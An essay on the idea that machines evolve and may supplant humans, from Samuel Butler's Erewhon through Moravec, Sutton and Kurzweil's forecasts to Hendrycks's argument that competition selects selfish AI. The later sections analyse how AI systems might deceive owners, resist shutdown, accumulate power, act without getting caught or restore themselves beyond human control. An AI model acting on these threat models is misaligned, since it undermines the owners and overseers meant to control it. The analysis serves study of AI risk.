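# Whether machines could become alive and supplant humans as technology advances

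## The claim and its origin in Samuel Butler

Since the mid-nineteenth century, several writers have argued that machines evolve much as plants and animals do, that they may one day count as living things, and that they will eventually displace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. Some dread this outcome and others look forward to it. The argument starts with Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English novelist who farmed sheep in New Zealand as a young man. Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* reached him there soon after it was published in 1859. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter Butler wrote under the pen name Cellarius about what the theory might mean for machinery.

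Butler contrasted the progress from the simple lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, with the slow development of animals and plants. He wrote that a new kingdom of "mechanical life" had appeared, following the animals as the animals had followed the plants. In his account, the pocket watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He thought machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection.

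Butler argued that people were building mankind's successor, chiefly by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. People already fuelled, repaired and built machines, and more men took up this work every day. Eventually people would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. They would live comfortably because the machines would depend on them, above all to reproduce, at least until machines had reproductive organs of their own. Butler nevertheless called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if his readers thought this impossible, their slavery had already begun.

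### The argument of *Erewhon*

Butler rewrote the letter twice and worked it into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose narrator discovers a country that has abolished most of its machinery. Three chapters are the narrator's translation of the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so.

The first of them, *The Book of the Machines*, begins with consciousness. The treatise's fictional author points out that consciousness arose on an Earth that was once a hot ball with a cooling crust, where an observer who knew no science would have sworn it never could. He then describes a plant that closes on flies but ignores raindrops, and a potato that sends its shoots across a dark cellar towards the window. Either such mechanical behaviour already involves some consciousness, in which case the higher machines have the germs of it too, or conscious people descend from things that had none,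 in which case conscious machines may descend from the present ones. This dilemma removes one reason for thinking conscious machines impossible, but it gives no reason to expect them, since most of the matter on the cooling Earth never became conscious.

The author bases the expectation on speed. He asks readers to suppose that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and then to look at what machines have done in the last thousand. He fears how quickly machines are changing rather than any machine that now exists. This is a loose extrapolation. Engines had become stronger and more exact, but nobody had measured any movement towards awareness, and fast improvement in one respect is little evidence of improvement in another.

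The second chapter, *The Machines*, argues that people may be part of the reproductive system of machines. This answers the objection that machines have no such system and so cannot have descendants. In the book's best-known comparison, red clover cannot reproduce unless the humble bee carries its pollen, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system, which includes the bee. Another objection is that machines do not produce their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. The chapter replies that a butterfly does not produce a butterfly directly either, but lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before there is another butterfly. It also argues that a steam engine is less like one animal than like a city, because each of its parts has its own special breeders.

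The clover comparison is partly sound. Many organisms cannot reproduce without help from another species, so the need for human help does not by itself exclude machines. But the comparison leaves out how much more an engineer contributes than a bee, which carries pollen without knowing anything about clover. The engineer knows the whole plan of the engine and can change it at will.

The treatise then moves from biology to a more economic argument. The author accepts the objection that machines exist only to serve and that people scrap any that serve badly, but he uses it to support his own case. Animals improve by struggling with one another, and because machines cannot struggle, their owners do it for them. A man who keeps up with the best machinery prospers, while one who keeps an inferior engine falls behind his competitors. Each person acts in his own interest, and together their choices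 speed up the development of machines. People also become more dependent on machines. The author reckons that if people lost all their machines and all knowledge of mechanics, all but a few miserable survivors would die within six weeks. The economic argument has aged better than the rest of the treatise because it does not depend on machines wanting anything.

The concluding chapter of *The Machines* disputes the idea that an engine driver has free will while his engine does not. An engine with steam up must run, and its driver seems able to stop it whenever he likes, but the chapter argues that he stops only where his employers and the state of the line require it. He keeps driving because he gets food and warmth for it, much as the engine gets coal. The chapter also describes people who foresee rule by machines and do not mind. They expect cheaper food and clothing and kind masters, and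 the change will be so gradual that nobody will ever feel robbed. The chapter firmly rejects their view and demands the destruction of every improvement of the last three hundred years. After years of arguing over whether to spare a type of laundry mangle, the Erewhonians agree to go back 271 years instead, and a ruinous civil war follows.

### The reply, and whether Butler was joking

Butler also presented the opposing case, through a second Erewhonian author who argues that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, not a rival species. He calls man a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, the evolution of machines is the present form of human evolution. The second author worries that machines will make the weak as capable as the strong, so that competition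 no longer weeds anyone out, and that the human body may shrink to a useless remnant attached to its equipment. He also ranks rich people as higher organisms than poor people because they own more of these limbs.

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a study of early writing about self-reproducing machines, trace this reply to *Lucubratio Ebria*, another letter that Butler sent to the same newspaper in 1865. The reply loses the argument in the novel. Its strength depends on whether people direct the machines. A spade does nothing until someone picks it up, so it is natural enough to call it a limb. The description fits less well as a machine does more without anyone's direction, and Butler had already pointed to engines that oiled themselves and governed their own speed.

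Early reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* for an attempt to make Darwin look absurd. Butler denied this in the 1872 preface to the second edition, where he expressed the deepest admiration for Darwin and hinted that his real target was a different book that showed the "specious misuse of analogy". He told Darwin privately that he meant *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler.

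The text is plainly satirical in part. The author of the treatise reasons from evolution for three chapters, then announces that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that any ancestor of his had been other than human, which sounds much like Darwin's critics at the time. But Butler returned to the idea over nine years, which suggests that he was not only joking. In his preface of 1901 he wrote that the view of machines in his second article had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he thought quite sound. He may not have known himself how far he believed the treatise. His phrase about analogy is still a fair warning to its readers. The comparison with clover helps the argument because it corrects a mistake about what reproduction requires, but giving the steam engine a pulse and a stomach only makes the treatise more vivid.

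### From Butler to Turing

Other writers soon took up the idea. The most famous stage version is Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made from biochemical materials. They cannot feel or reproduce, and they do most of the work in the factory that makes them. After one of the scientists gives some of them pain and irritability, they come to despise their masters and revolt. The besieged humans can bargain only with the secret formula for the living material, without which the robots will wear out and die out. Taylor and Dorin note that, of the early authors they survey, only Čapek seriously considers the possibility that people might keep control of how machines reproduce. He also replaced the slow, comfortable human decline that Butler imagined with an uprising, and popular fiction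 has mostly followed him.

The mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, returned to Butler's idea in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (c. 1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider what would follow. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would probably soon surpass human abilities. At some stage, he said, people should "expect the machines to take control", in the way that *Erewhon* describes. Turing's argument is much shorter than Butler's because it relies only on machines' intelligence and does not require them to reproduce or be alive.

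### Separating the claims

Butler ran together several claims that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. Modern versions of the argument contain five.

1. Machines evolve. Their designs change over the generations by a process of the same kind as the one that shaped organisms.
2. Machines can become alive. The answer depends partly on the definition of life, which biologists dispute.
3. Machines can act and persist without people. They would have to find energy, repair themselves and make more machines with no human hands involved.
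4. Machines would displace people, whether from their work, from control over the future or from existence.
5. Nobody could prevent it.

All five are claims about what is or will be the case. Successionism is a value judgement, that displacement would be good or at least that people should not resist it. Evidence for the forecasts does not support that judgement. Butler's letter shows that someone can predict displacement and still oppose it. He praised the machines of the future as free of envy, greed and guilt, and predicted that people would be better off under them, but he wanted every machine destroyed.

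Machines could supplant people without being alive. During the twentieth century, tractors, lorries and cars took over most of the work of horses in industrial countries. Tractors did the work for less, so farmers who bought them could undersell farmers who did not. The same pressure could act on people. A firm has a reason to replace an employee with a machine that does the same task for less, and once it does, its competitors have a stronger reason to follow. If this happened in enough occupations, including managing companies and governing countries, people would lose their leading place to machines that no biologist would call alive. Being alive would not be enough for machines to supplant people either, since people keep living things such as yeast for their own use.

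What machines need in order to displace people depends on what "displace" means. In Butler's version, people lose their supremacy but survive as servants, so the machines can remain entirely dependent on human labour. He said that if mankind disappeared, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without their animals, or worse. The prediction that people will die out and machines will carry on is stronger, and it holds only if machines can maintain themselves without people.

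Butler took both sides on whether people could stop machines from supplanting them. In 1863 he treated any reluctance to destroy the machines as proof that it was too late, so no evidence could count against his argument. In 1872 he had the Erewhonians succeed in destroying theirs, though with terrible losses. They had the advantage of living in a country cut off by mountains, where no neighbour that kept its machines could overtake them.

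### What natural selection requires

People say that fashions, languages and car designs evolve. The usual test of whether machines evolve in Darwin's sense comes from *The Units of Selection*, a 1970 paper by the American biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection acts on any population that meets three conditions, none of which refers to genes, cells or life. The members differ from one another (variation), some leave more descendants than others because of those differences (differential reproduction), and descendants tend to share their parents' differences (inheritance).

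Butler had published a good example in December 1862, about six months before his letter on machines, in a dialogue on Darwin's theory reprinted in the collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). It concerns the cats that had spread over the New Zealand sheep runs. With plenty of quail to eat and no enemies, the cats multiply until food runs short. The quicker and more cunning cats survive the famine and breed, their kittens take after them, and over the generations the cats of the district become quicker and more cunning.

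The process stops if any one condition is missing. If all the cats were equally quick, famine would kill them at random. If quick cats left no more kittens than slow ones, the proportion of quick cats would stay the same, and if kittens never inherited quickness, each generation would be no quicker than the last. Darwin thought the dialogue explained his theory so clearly and accurately that he sent it to a magazine editor, hoping it would be reprinted.

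Steam engines loosely meet the three conditions. Designs differ, manufacturers build far more of some than of others, and a new engine mostly resembles earlier ones. But buyers and engineers choose which designs survive, as a farmer chooses which animals to keep in his flock, and biologists call evolution under such selection domestication. Engineers also introduce many of the variations on purpose.

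Butler's answer about the thimble can be improved by asking what exactly is evolving. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the British biologist Richard Dawkins popularised the word "replicator" for anything whose structure gets copied, with occasional changes that get copied in turn. If someone dents a thimble, the next thimble from the factory has no dent, because the factory works from a die and a drawing. The thimble is therefore not a replicator, even though people make many copies of it. If someone alters the drawing and other factories copy the altered version, the change spreads, so the drawing is a replicator. A butterfly's egg differs from a thimble because a change in the genes it carries can turn up in the next butterfly and in that butterfly's eggs.

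A replicator does not have to copy itself. Genes need the machinery of a cell to be copied, and when people copy a computer program from disk to disk, any altered line carries over to every later copy. Butler was therefore right that human help does not disqualify machines as replicators. In the machines of his day, however, the design was what passed from one generation to the next, through drawings, workshops and engineers' memories.

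Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, a contemporary of Butler's who later became a leading economist, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine of wheels and bands that could learn from experience. As Taylor and Dorin recount, he then supposed that it might make others like itself, that these descendants might vary slightly by accident, and that the ones best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run the longest. Unlike Butler's steam engines, Marshall's machines would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions without a buyer or engineer involved.

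## The view that machines are the next stage of evolution

Electronic computers were a better candidate for Butler's argument than the steam engine. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the argument in a 1964 BBC *Horizon* programme, which The Marginalian's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Future in 1964, Gets It Oddly Right* (2011) revisits. He called the computers of the day "complete morons", but thought computers would start to think within a generation and eventually outthink their makers. In a passage that O'Toole (2026) transcribes in *Quote Origin*, Clarke suspected that biological evolution was nearly over and that a mechanical evolution, thousands of times faster, was beginning.

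Clarke cited as a precedent modern humans' superseding of the Neanderthals and the Cro-Magnons. The Cro-Magnons were early members of our own species, so only the Neanderthals support his comparison. They vanished after modern humans reached Europe, so one intelligent kind of creature can give way to another, but Clarke did not explain how computers would replace humans. In a 1968 radio interview quoted in StarDate's *Arthur C. Clarke*, he was more tentative, saying that the next stage "may be electronic" and might itself give way to pure energy or spirit.

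### Culture as a second heredity

In *The Universal Robot*, an essay from the early 1990s, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people have a biological heredity, carried in DNA, and a cultural one, passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, more recently, machines. Culture changes much faster than DNA, holds more information by his estimate, and has gradually taken over work that human bodies and brains used to do. It still needs people to carry it, but he argued that with fully intelligent robots it could continue without human biology.

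This is a stronger argument than Clarke's because it makes clear what machines would inherit from people, namely their skills and knowledge. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec pointed out an advantage machines have over animals: each animal has to learn for itself, whereas engineers can train one machine for months and copy the result into any number of others. Every customer's copy of a speech-recognition program, for example, is already trained.

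Moravec expected such machines to be able to replace people in every essential task, including running companies and doing research. Industry would move into the solar system and leave the Earth as a nature preserve. He welcomed this and called the machines our children. However, his mechanism would preserve human culture, not necessarily humans themselves.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec also tried to measure the speed of this change by comparing the largest nervous systems in the fossil record with the memory of large computers. Worm-like animals with a few hundred neurons appeared over 570 million years ago, and computers with a few hundred bits of memory around 1940. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons about 470 million years ago, and computers reached 100,000 bits by 1955. Extending the comparison to the human brain's 100 billion neurons, he found that computers gained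 about as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years. He concluded that engineers were re-evolving mind ten million times faster than nature had.

The division is correct, but it compares only sizes. Moravec admitted that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, and said that a different match would not change the rate. A different match would also not show whether a memory of a given size thinks. A hundred billion bits is 12.5 gigabytes, less than an ordinary laptop now holds.

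### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec's better-known calculation starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and programmers had already written software that does part of its job. The retina reports on about a million points of the image, roughly ten times a second, signalling edges and movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. Moravec then scaled up by volume, taking the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

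- Retina: 1 million points × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 1,000 million instructions a second.
- Brain: 1,000 million × 100,000 = 100 million million instructions a second, or 10¹⁴.

The multiplication is right, but the size ratio is rough. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec counted only the layer of the retina that processes images, which is a tenth of a millimetre thick. He put its weight at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times as heavy. He gives the retina's width as two centimetres, and a disc of that width and thickness would weigh closer to 0.03 grams. That would lower the ratio to about 50,000, a difference that hardly matters in a calculation this approximate.

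The decision to scale by volume matters much more. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons, only a thousand times as many as the retina's 100 million. Scaling by neuron count would give 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of his answer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he had used neuron counts in the 1980s, when he arrived at 10¹³. He had switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A larger neuron may well do more computing, since it has room for more connections, but nobody had shown that computing increases in proportion to volume.

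Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for the estimate.

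Later work has not changed Moravec's figure much. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (2020), he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure, would be enough. One of his methods, based on signalling between neurons, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

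If computers keep getting faster at a steady exponential rate, this uncertainty changes the forecast date less than one might expect. If their speed doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold underestimate of the brain's computing power delays the result by less than seven years. If it doubles every two years, the delay is about thirteen years.

A more serious problem is that the estimate covers only the detection of edges and movement, and assumes that the rest of the brain does similar work with a similar amount of computation. It also assumes that an efficient program can skip the biological detail. John Stevens, writing in *Byte* magazine in 1985 and quoted in a Physics Forums thread on Moravec's question, reckoned that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second of one retinal nerve cell's activity.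 Moravec estimated that a single Cray 2 had the power of the whole retina. Both could be right, because Stevens meant the computation needed to reproduce the cell, and Moravec meant the computation needed to reproduce its useful output. Engineers knew what the useful output was for the retina but not for most of the brain, and Moravec himself called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

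A fast enough computer would still need the right program, just as a newborn has a brain but must learn to talk. Carlsmith's report, published by Open Philanthropy, separates the hardware needed to run a system from the hardware needed to train it, and Moravec's figure covers only running. Moravec expected factories to train robot minds on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, but he did not work out how much training a humanlike mind would take.

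### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. His argument for succession needs no figure for the brain. He gave it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025):

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that could settle how the world is run.
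2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any person's.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". If people keep pace by augmenting themselves, all four premises can be true even if machines never succeed humanity. The premises also allow ordinary people to keep a good deal of power, since one party can gain power without taking all of it. They do not establish when succession will happen or that it will be good, although Sutton encourages people to think positively about it. His remark that humanity lacks a single will describes the present, but his conclusion requires this to remain true until superintelligence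 arrives. A few governments acting together might change the result without worldwide consensus.

Sutton does not expect current methods to make the second premise true. He thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a dead end because they learn from what people have written and do not keep learning from what happens to them. Erden (2025) describes the technical obstacle in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*. When engineers train a neural network on a new task, it tends to lose what it learned on earlier ones. They can mix old examples back into the training, but the store of examples and the computation needed to process it keep growing. Sutton's premise includes the word "eventually", so it allows for any delay this causes, but it is also very hard to refute because no failure so far would count against it.

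The conclusion depends most on the premise that intelligence brings power. Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, gave the usual reason for believing it in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He observed that people are neither the strongest nor the fastest animals and owe their dominance to intelligence. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, who would therefore lose their dominance and end up as slaves or pets.

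The same article contains a good counterexample. Warwick imagines the birth of a superhuman with a thousand times normal brainpower, and says that people could probably drop it in the Thames one night and sleep soundly. Despite its intelligence, the superhuman is alone and physically at the mercy of others. The cleverest people also seldom run human societies, which is a further reason for doubt.

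Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the *computational part* of the ability to achieve goals. The rest of that ability includes tools, money, allies and legal rights, and a brilliant machine could have none of them. To gain power, it would also need a goal that more resources would help it achieve. If a company owns the machine and directs its work, the company collects the gains, and the people who control the company become more powerful.

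The comparison with other animals may also overstate the role of intelligence. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic. Hunters learn it from their elders, who inherited many generations of small improvements. Sutton agreed, but thought this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. If Henrich is right, human dominance depends heavily on sharing and accumulating knowledge. That weakens the premise as Sutton worded it, but it gives little reason to expect humans to stay dominant, because machines can copy knowledge far more easily than people can teach it.

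The premise is more convincing if people give machines the money and weapons they lack, and competition between owners, as Butler argued, gives them a reason to. If firms and armies that let AI systems make their decisions outdo those that keep people in charge, the systems will acquire these resources without seizing them. Moravec expected whole corporations with no human employees or investors. The systems' power would then come from competition between their owners and users, and their intelligence would only make it worthwhile to hand over control.

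Sutton distinguishes succession from evolution by natural selection. He says that people, animals and plants are replicators, which reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas people design AI systems, and those systems may design others without replication. This contrast is too sharp, because a design that engineers reuse with changes is itself a replicator, like the drawing from which a factory makes thimbles. In the same interview, Sutton also wonders whether an AI with spare computing power should make copies of itself.

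### How the dated forecasts have fared

Several of these writers gave dates, so their predictions can be checked. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the most. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $4,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019. By 2029, he expected machines to routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell them from people. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added 2045 for the singularity, a transformation of human life in which people merge with their machines, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the 2029 and 2045 dates.

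| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Ultra-intelligent machines, "probably" | 2001 | Wrong |
| Warwick, 1997 | Robots with the brainpower of a cat | 2002 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots, with minds like a lizard's, that can do almost any simple chore | 2010 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $4,000 computer as fast as a brain, on his figure | 2019 | Wrong |
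| Moravec, 2004 | A $1,000 computer as fast as a brain, on his figure | About 2030 | Roughly met, early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines routinely pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellect | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Warwick, 1997 | Robots more intelligent than people | 2007–2047 | Open |

Warwick's dates come from the publisher's description of his book *March of the Machines*. His prediction is not very risky because it allows forty years for the event.

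Kurzweil's hardware forecast missed by a wide margin. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) cites 11 trillion operations a second for an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000, less than a thousandth of what he had predicted. Moravec's lower target has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 dollars), does slightly over 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. The match is approximate because the card needs a computer around it and reaches that speed only on work that can be split into many parallel parts.

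When Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* was reissued in 2008, it still gave 2010 as the arrival date for a person-sized robot that could do almost any simple chore. The home robot then on sale was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that moved at random and could get stuck in clutter. The reissue also raised its estimate of the computing power a lizard's mind requires from 5,000 million to 20,000 million instructions a second, and a guppy's from 1,000 million to 10,000 million, but left the human estimate unchanged. These estimates changed too much in nine years to be a firm basis for ranking machines against animals.

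Moravec said what would prove him wrong: if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain and still lacked some animal or human skill, then brains must have some ability that computers lack. Lizard-level hardware, even by the higher figure, became cheap long ago without producing a robot that could do the chores. This shows that sufficient hardware can exist for many years without the skill, but it does not refute Moravec, because the programs may have been poor.

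Kurzweil's other predictions for 2019 did badly too. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers judged 12% of them true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls in which the other person seems physically present. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* had already found his forecasts hard to score. His Turing-test date no longer seems eccentric, though it once looked like one of his boldest predictions.

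### Capabilities and forecasts in 2026

Progress in the 2020s reversed part of Moravec's timetable. He had expected robots to learn like small mammals in the 2010s, model the world like monkeys in the 2020s, and reason like humans in the 2030s. Instead, reasoning in words and mathematics came first, mostly in systems without bodies.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though a subsequent correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length.

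The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best score was about 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's memory-management features. Systems are quickly getting better at learning the rules of a new situation, though the gap between the two scores shows how much the result depends on the software around the model.

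AI agents look less capable in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Forecasters looking at this evidence disagree by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 60% chance that an AI system will have built its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as its community's date for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming artificial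 general intelligence arrives before 2100, its median expert expected it in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked its panel to imagine a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a high standard that still excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark works for a company that sells AI and sees its newest systems before outsiders do, which gives him better information but also a reason to expect rapid progress. These forecasts all concern what machines will be able to do, and a system could meet even the institute's definition while people still owned it and decided what it worked on.

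## The view that natural selection will favour machines over people

Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would make human ownership and control of AI systems unstable. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, with no motive to cooperate with people. He argues that even if some developers built unselfish systems, others would build less scrupulous ones that outcompeted them.

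### How competition selects AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because armies and companies adapt them to different purposes. They will inherit traits, because developers customise earlier versions, and even those who train a new system from scratch reuse old designs and data. They will also spread at different rates, because firms copy the systems that work well and drop the others.

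These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Browsers have therefore evolved in Lewontin's sense, mostly towards what their users like. Meeting the conditions shows that AI systems will evolve, but what they evolve into depends on what selects them.

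Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between states to favour machines over people. In his scenario, a company at first checks the work of its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. After months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the agent vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, so they fall behind their competitors. Butler's argument about the man with the inferior engine is similar, but it concerns machinery rather than decisions.

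Competition may also weaken the rules that agents follow. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has every option the first has and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. But the extra options help only if they earn more than they cost in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Cheating drives out honest firms in some markets but not others, depending largely on how often cheats get caught.

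Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. People could inspect the explicit rules of the chess computer Deep Blue. The later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquire abilities that their developers did not expect. Each time, developers gave up some understanding of their systems for better performance. This is good evidence that competition has not rewarded transparency enough to preserve it, but weaker evidence that it favours selfishness, since a system that nobody can inspect may still do its job faithfully.

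### What "selfish" means for a machine

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps something's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, so a system can be selfish without having feelings. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. The fluke has no intentions towards the ant, but flukes with this effect got into more livestock and left more descendants.

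An AI system would be selfish in the same way if its behaviour led to more copies of it at people's expense. Hendrycks lists several traits that could have this result. A system that only appears useful may still attract buyers. A system that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a business depends on it, will tend to outlast one that is easy to remove. A system that gathers money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to use more copies.

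This definition covers very different things. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but by that standard the tractors that replaced horses were selfish too. There is plenty of evidence that competition favours cheap labour-saving machines, which supports the prediction that people will lose work. That evidence does not show that competition favours machines that deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

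Whether selection favours selfish behaviour also depends on whom the behaviour harms. A company may keep a sales agent that misleads customers, but it has good reason to get rid of one it catches misleading the company. Buyers therefore select for loyalty to themselves wherever they can check it. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where buyers cannot check, and he expects such cases to become common as AI systems come to have more information than the people judging them.

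### Why help for people might not evolve

Natural selection has also produced altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms usually used to explain such behaviour and argues that none would reliably protect people from AI systems.

One explanation is kinship. An animal that helps its relatives helps copies of its own genes. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours such help when

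r × b > c

where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals, *b* is the benefit to the one that receives help and *c* is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. People and AI systems have practically no relatedness, so kinship gives AI systems no reason to bear any cost for people. It might lead them to favour one another.

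Altruism can also evolve because cooperative groups outcompete selfish ones. This would help people only if groups containing both people and AI systems did better than groups of AI systems alone. Hendrycks also does not trust AI systems to become kind by reasoning about morality. That would happen only if they could discover moral truths, those truths were good for people, and the systems acted on them.

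Reciprocity is more promising, since animals can gain by helping those who will help them in return. Hendrycks thinks it would protect people only while they had something to offer. Butler made a similar point in 1863, when he expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model to find out when Butler's reasoning holds.

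In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours helpful AI systems only if helping gives their own family an advantage. Dependence on people is not enough, because if one family makes people richer and they use the wealth to run more AI systems of every kind, the unhelpful families benefit just as much without the burden of helping. The advantage can come from the risk of shared failures. Copies of the same system can all fail at once, and if people prefer to restart the helpful ones, helpful families are more likely to recover.

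In an invented example, each self-directed copy leaves two copies in an ordinary generation, and each helpful one leaves only one because helping uses up resources. In one generation out of five, on average, a fault shuts down the whole family, and people restart only the helpful copies. A family with only helpful copies never grows, and one with none dies out at the first fault. Long-run growth is highest, at about 21% a generation, when 40% of the copies are helpful. But if more than a third of the self-directed copies also come back after a fault, whether because people misjudge them or because they can restart themselves, selection no longer favours any help.

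The model therefore supports Butler as long as machines need people and people choose carefully which machines to restore. But machines may learn to repair themselves, and people may choose less carefully because each would rather leave the effort of checking machines to others. Even if selection favours machines that give people some help, that help may be too little for people to survive. However, Lo and Zhao find that, under the model's assumptions, AI systems that cannot restore themselves cannot drive people to extinction, because a shrinking human population weakens them too.

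### How evolvable AI could arise

Hendrycks wrote mainly about systems that companies would choose to use. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI and robotics researcher Luc Steels considered what would happen if nobody made that choice. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. By evolvable AI they mean systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

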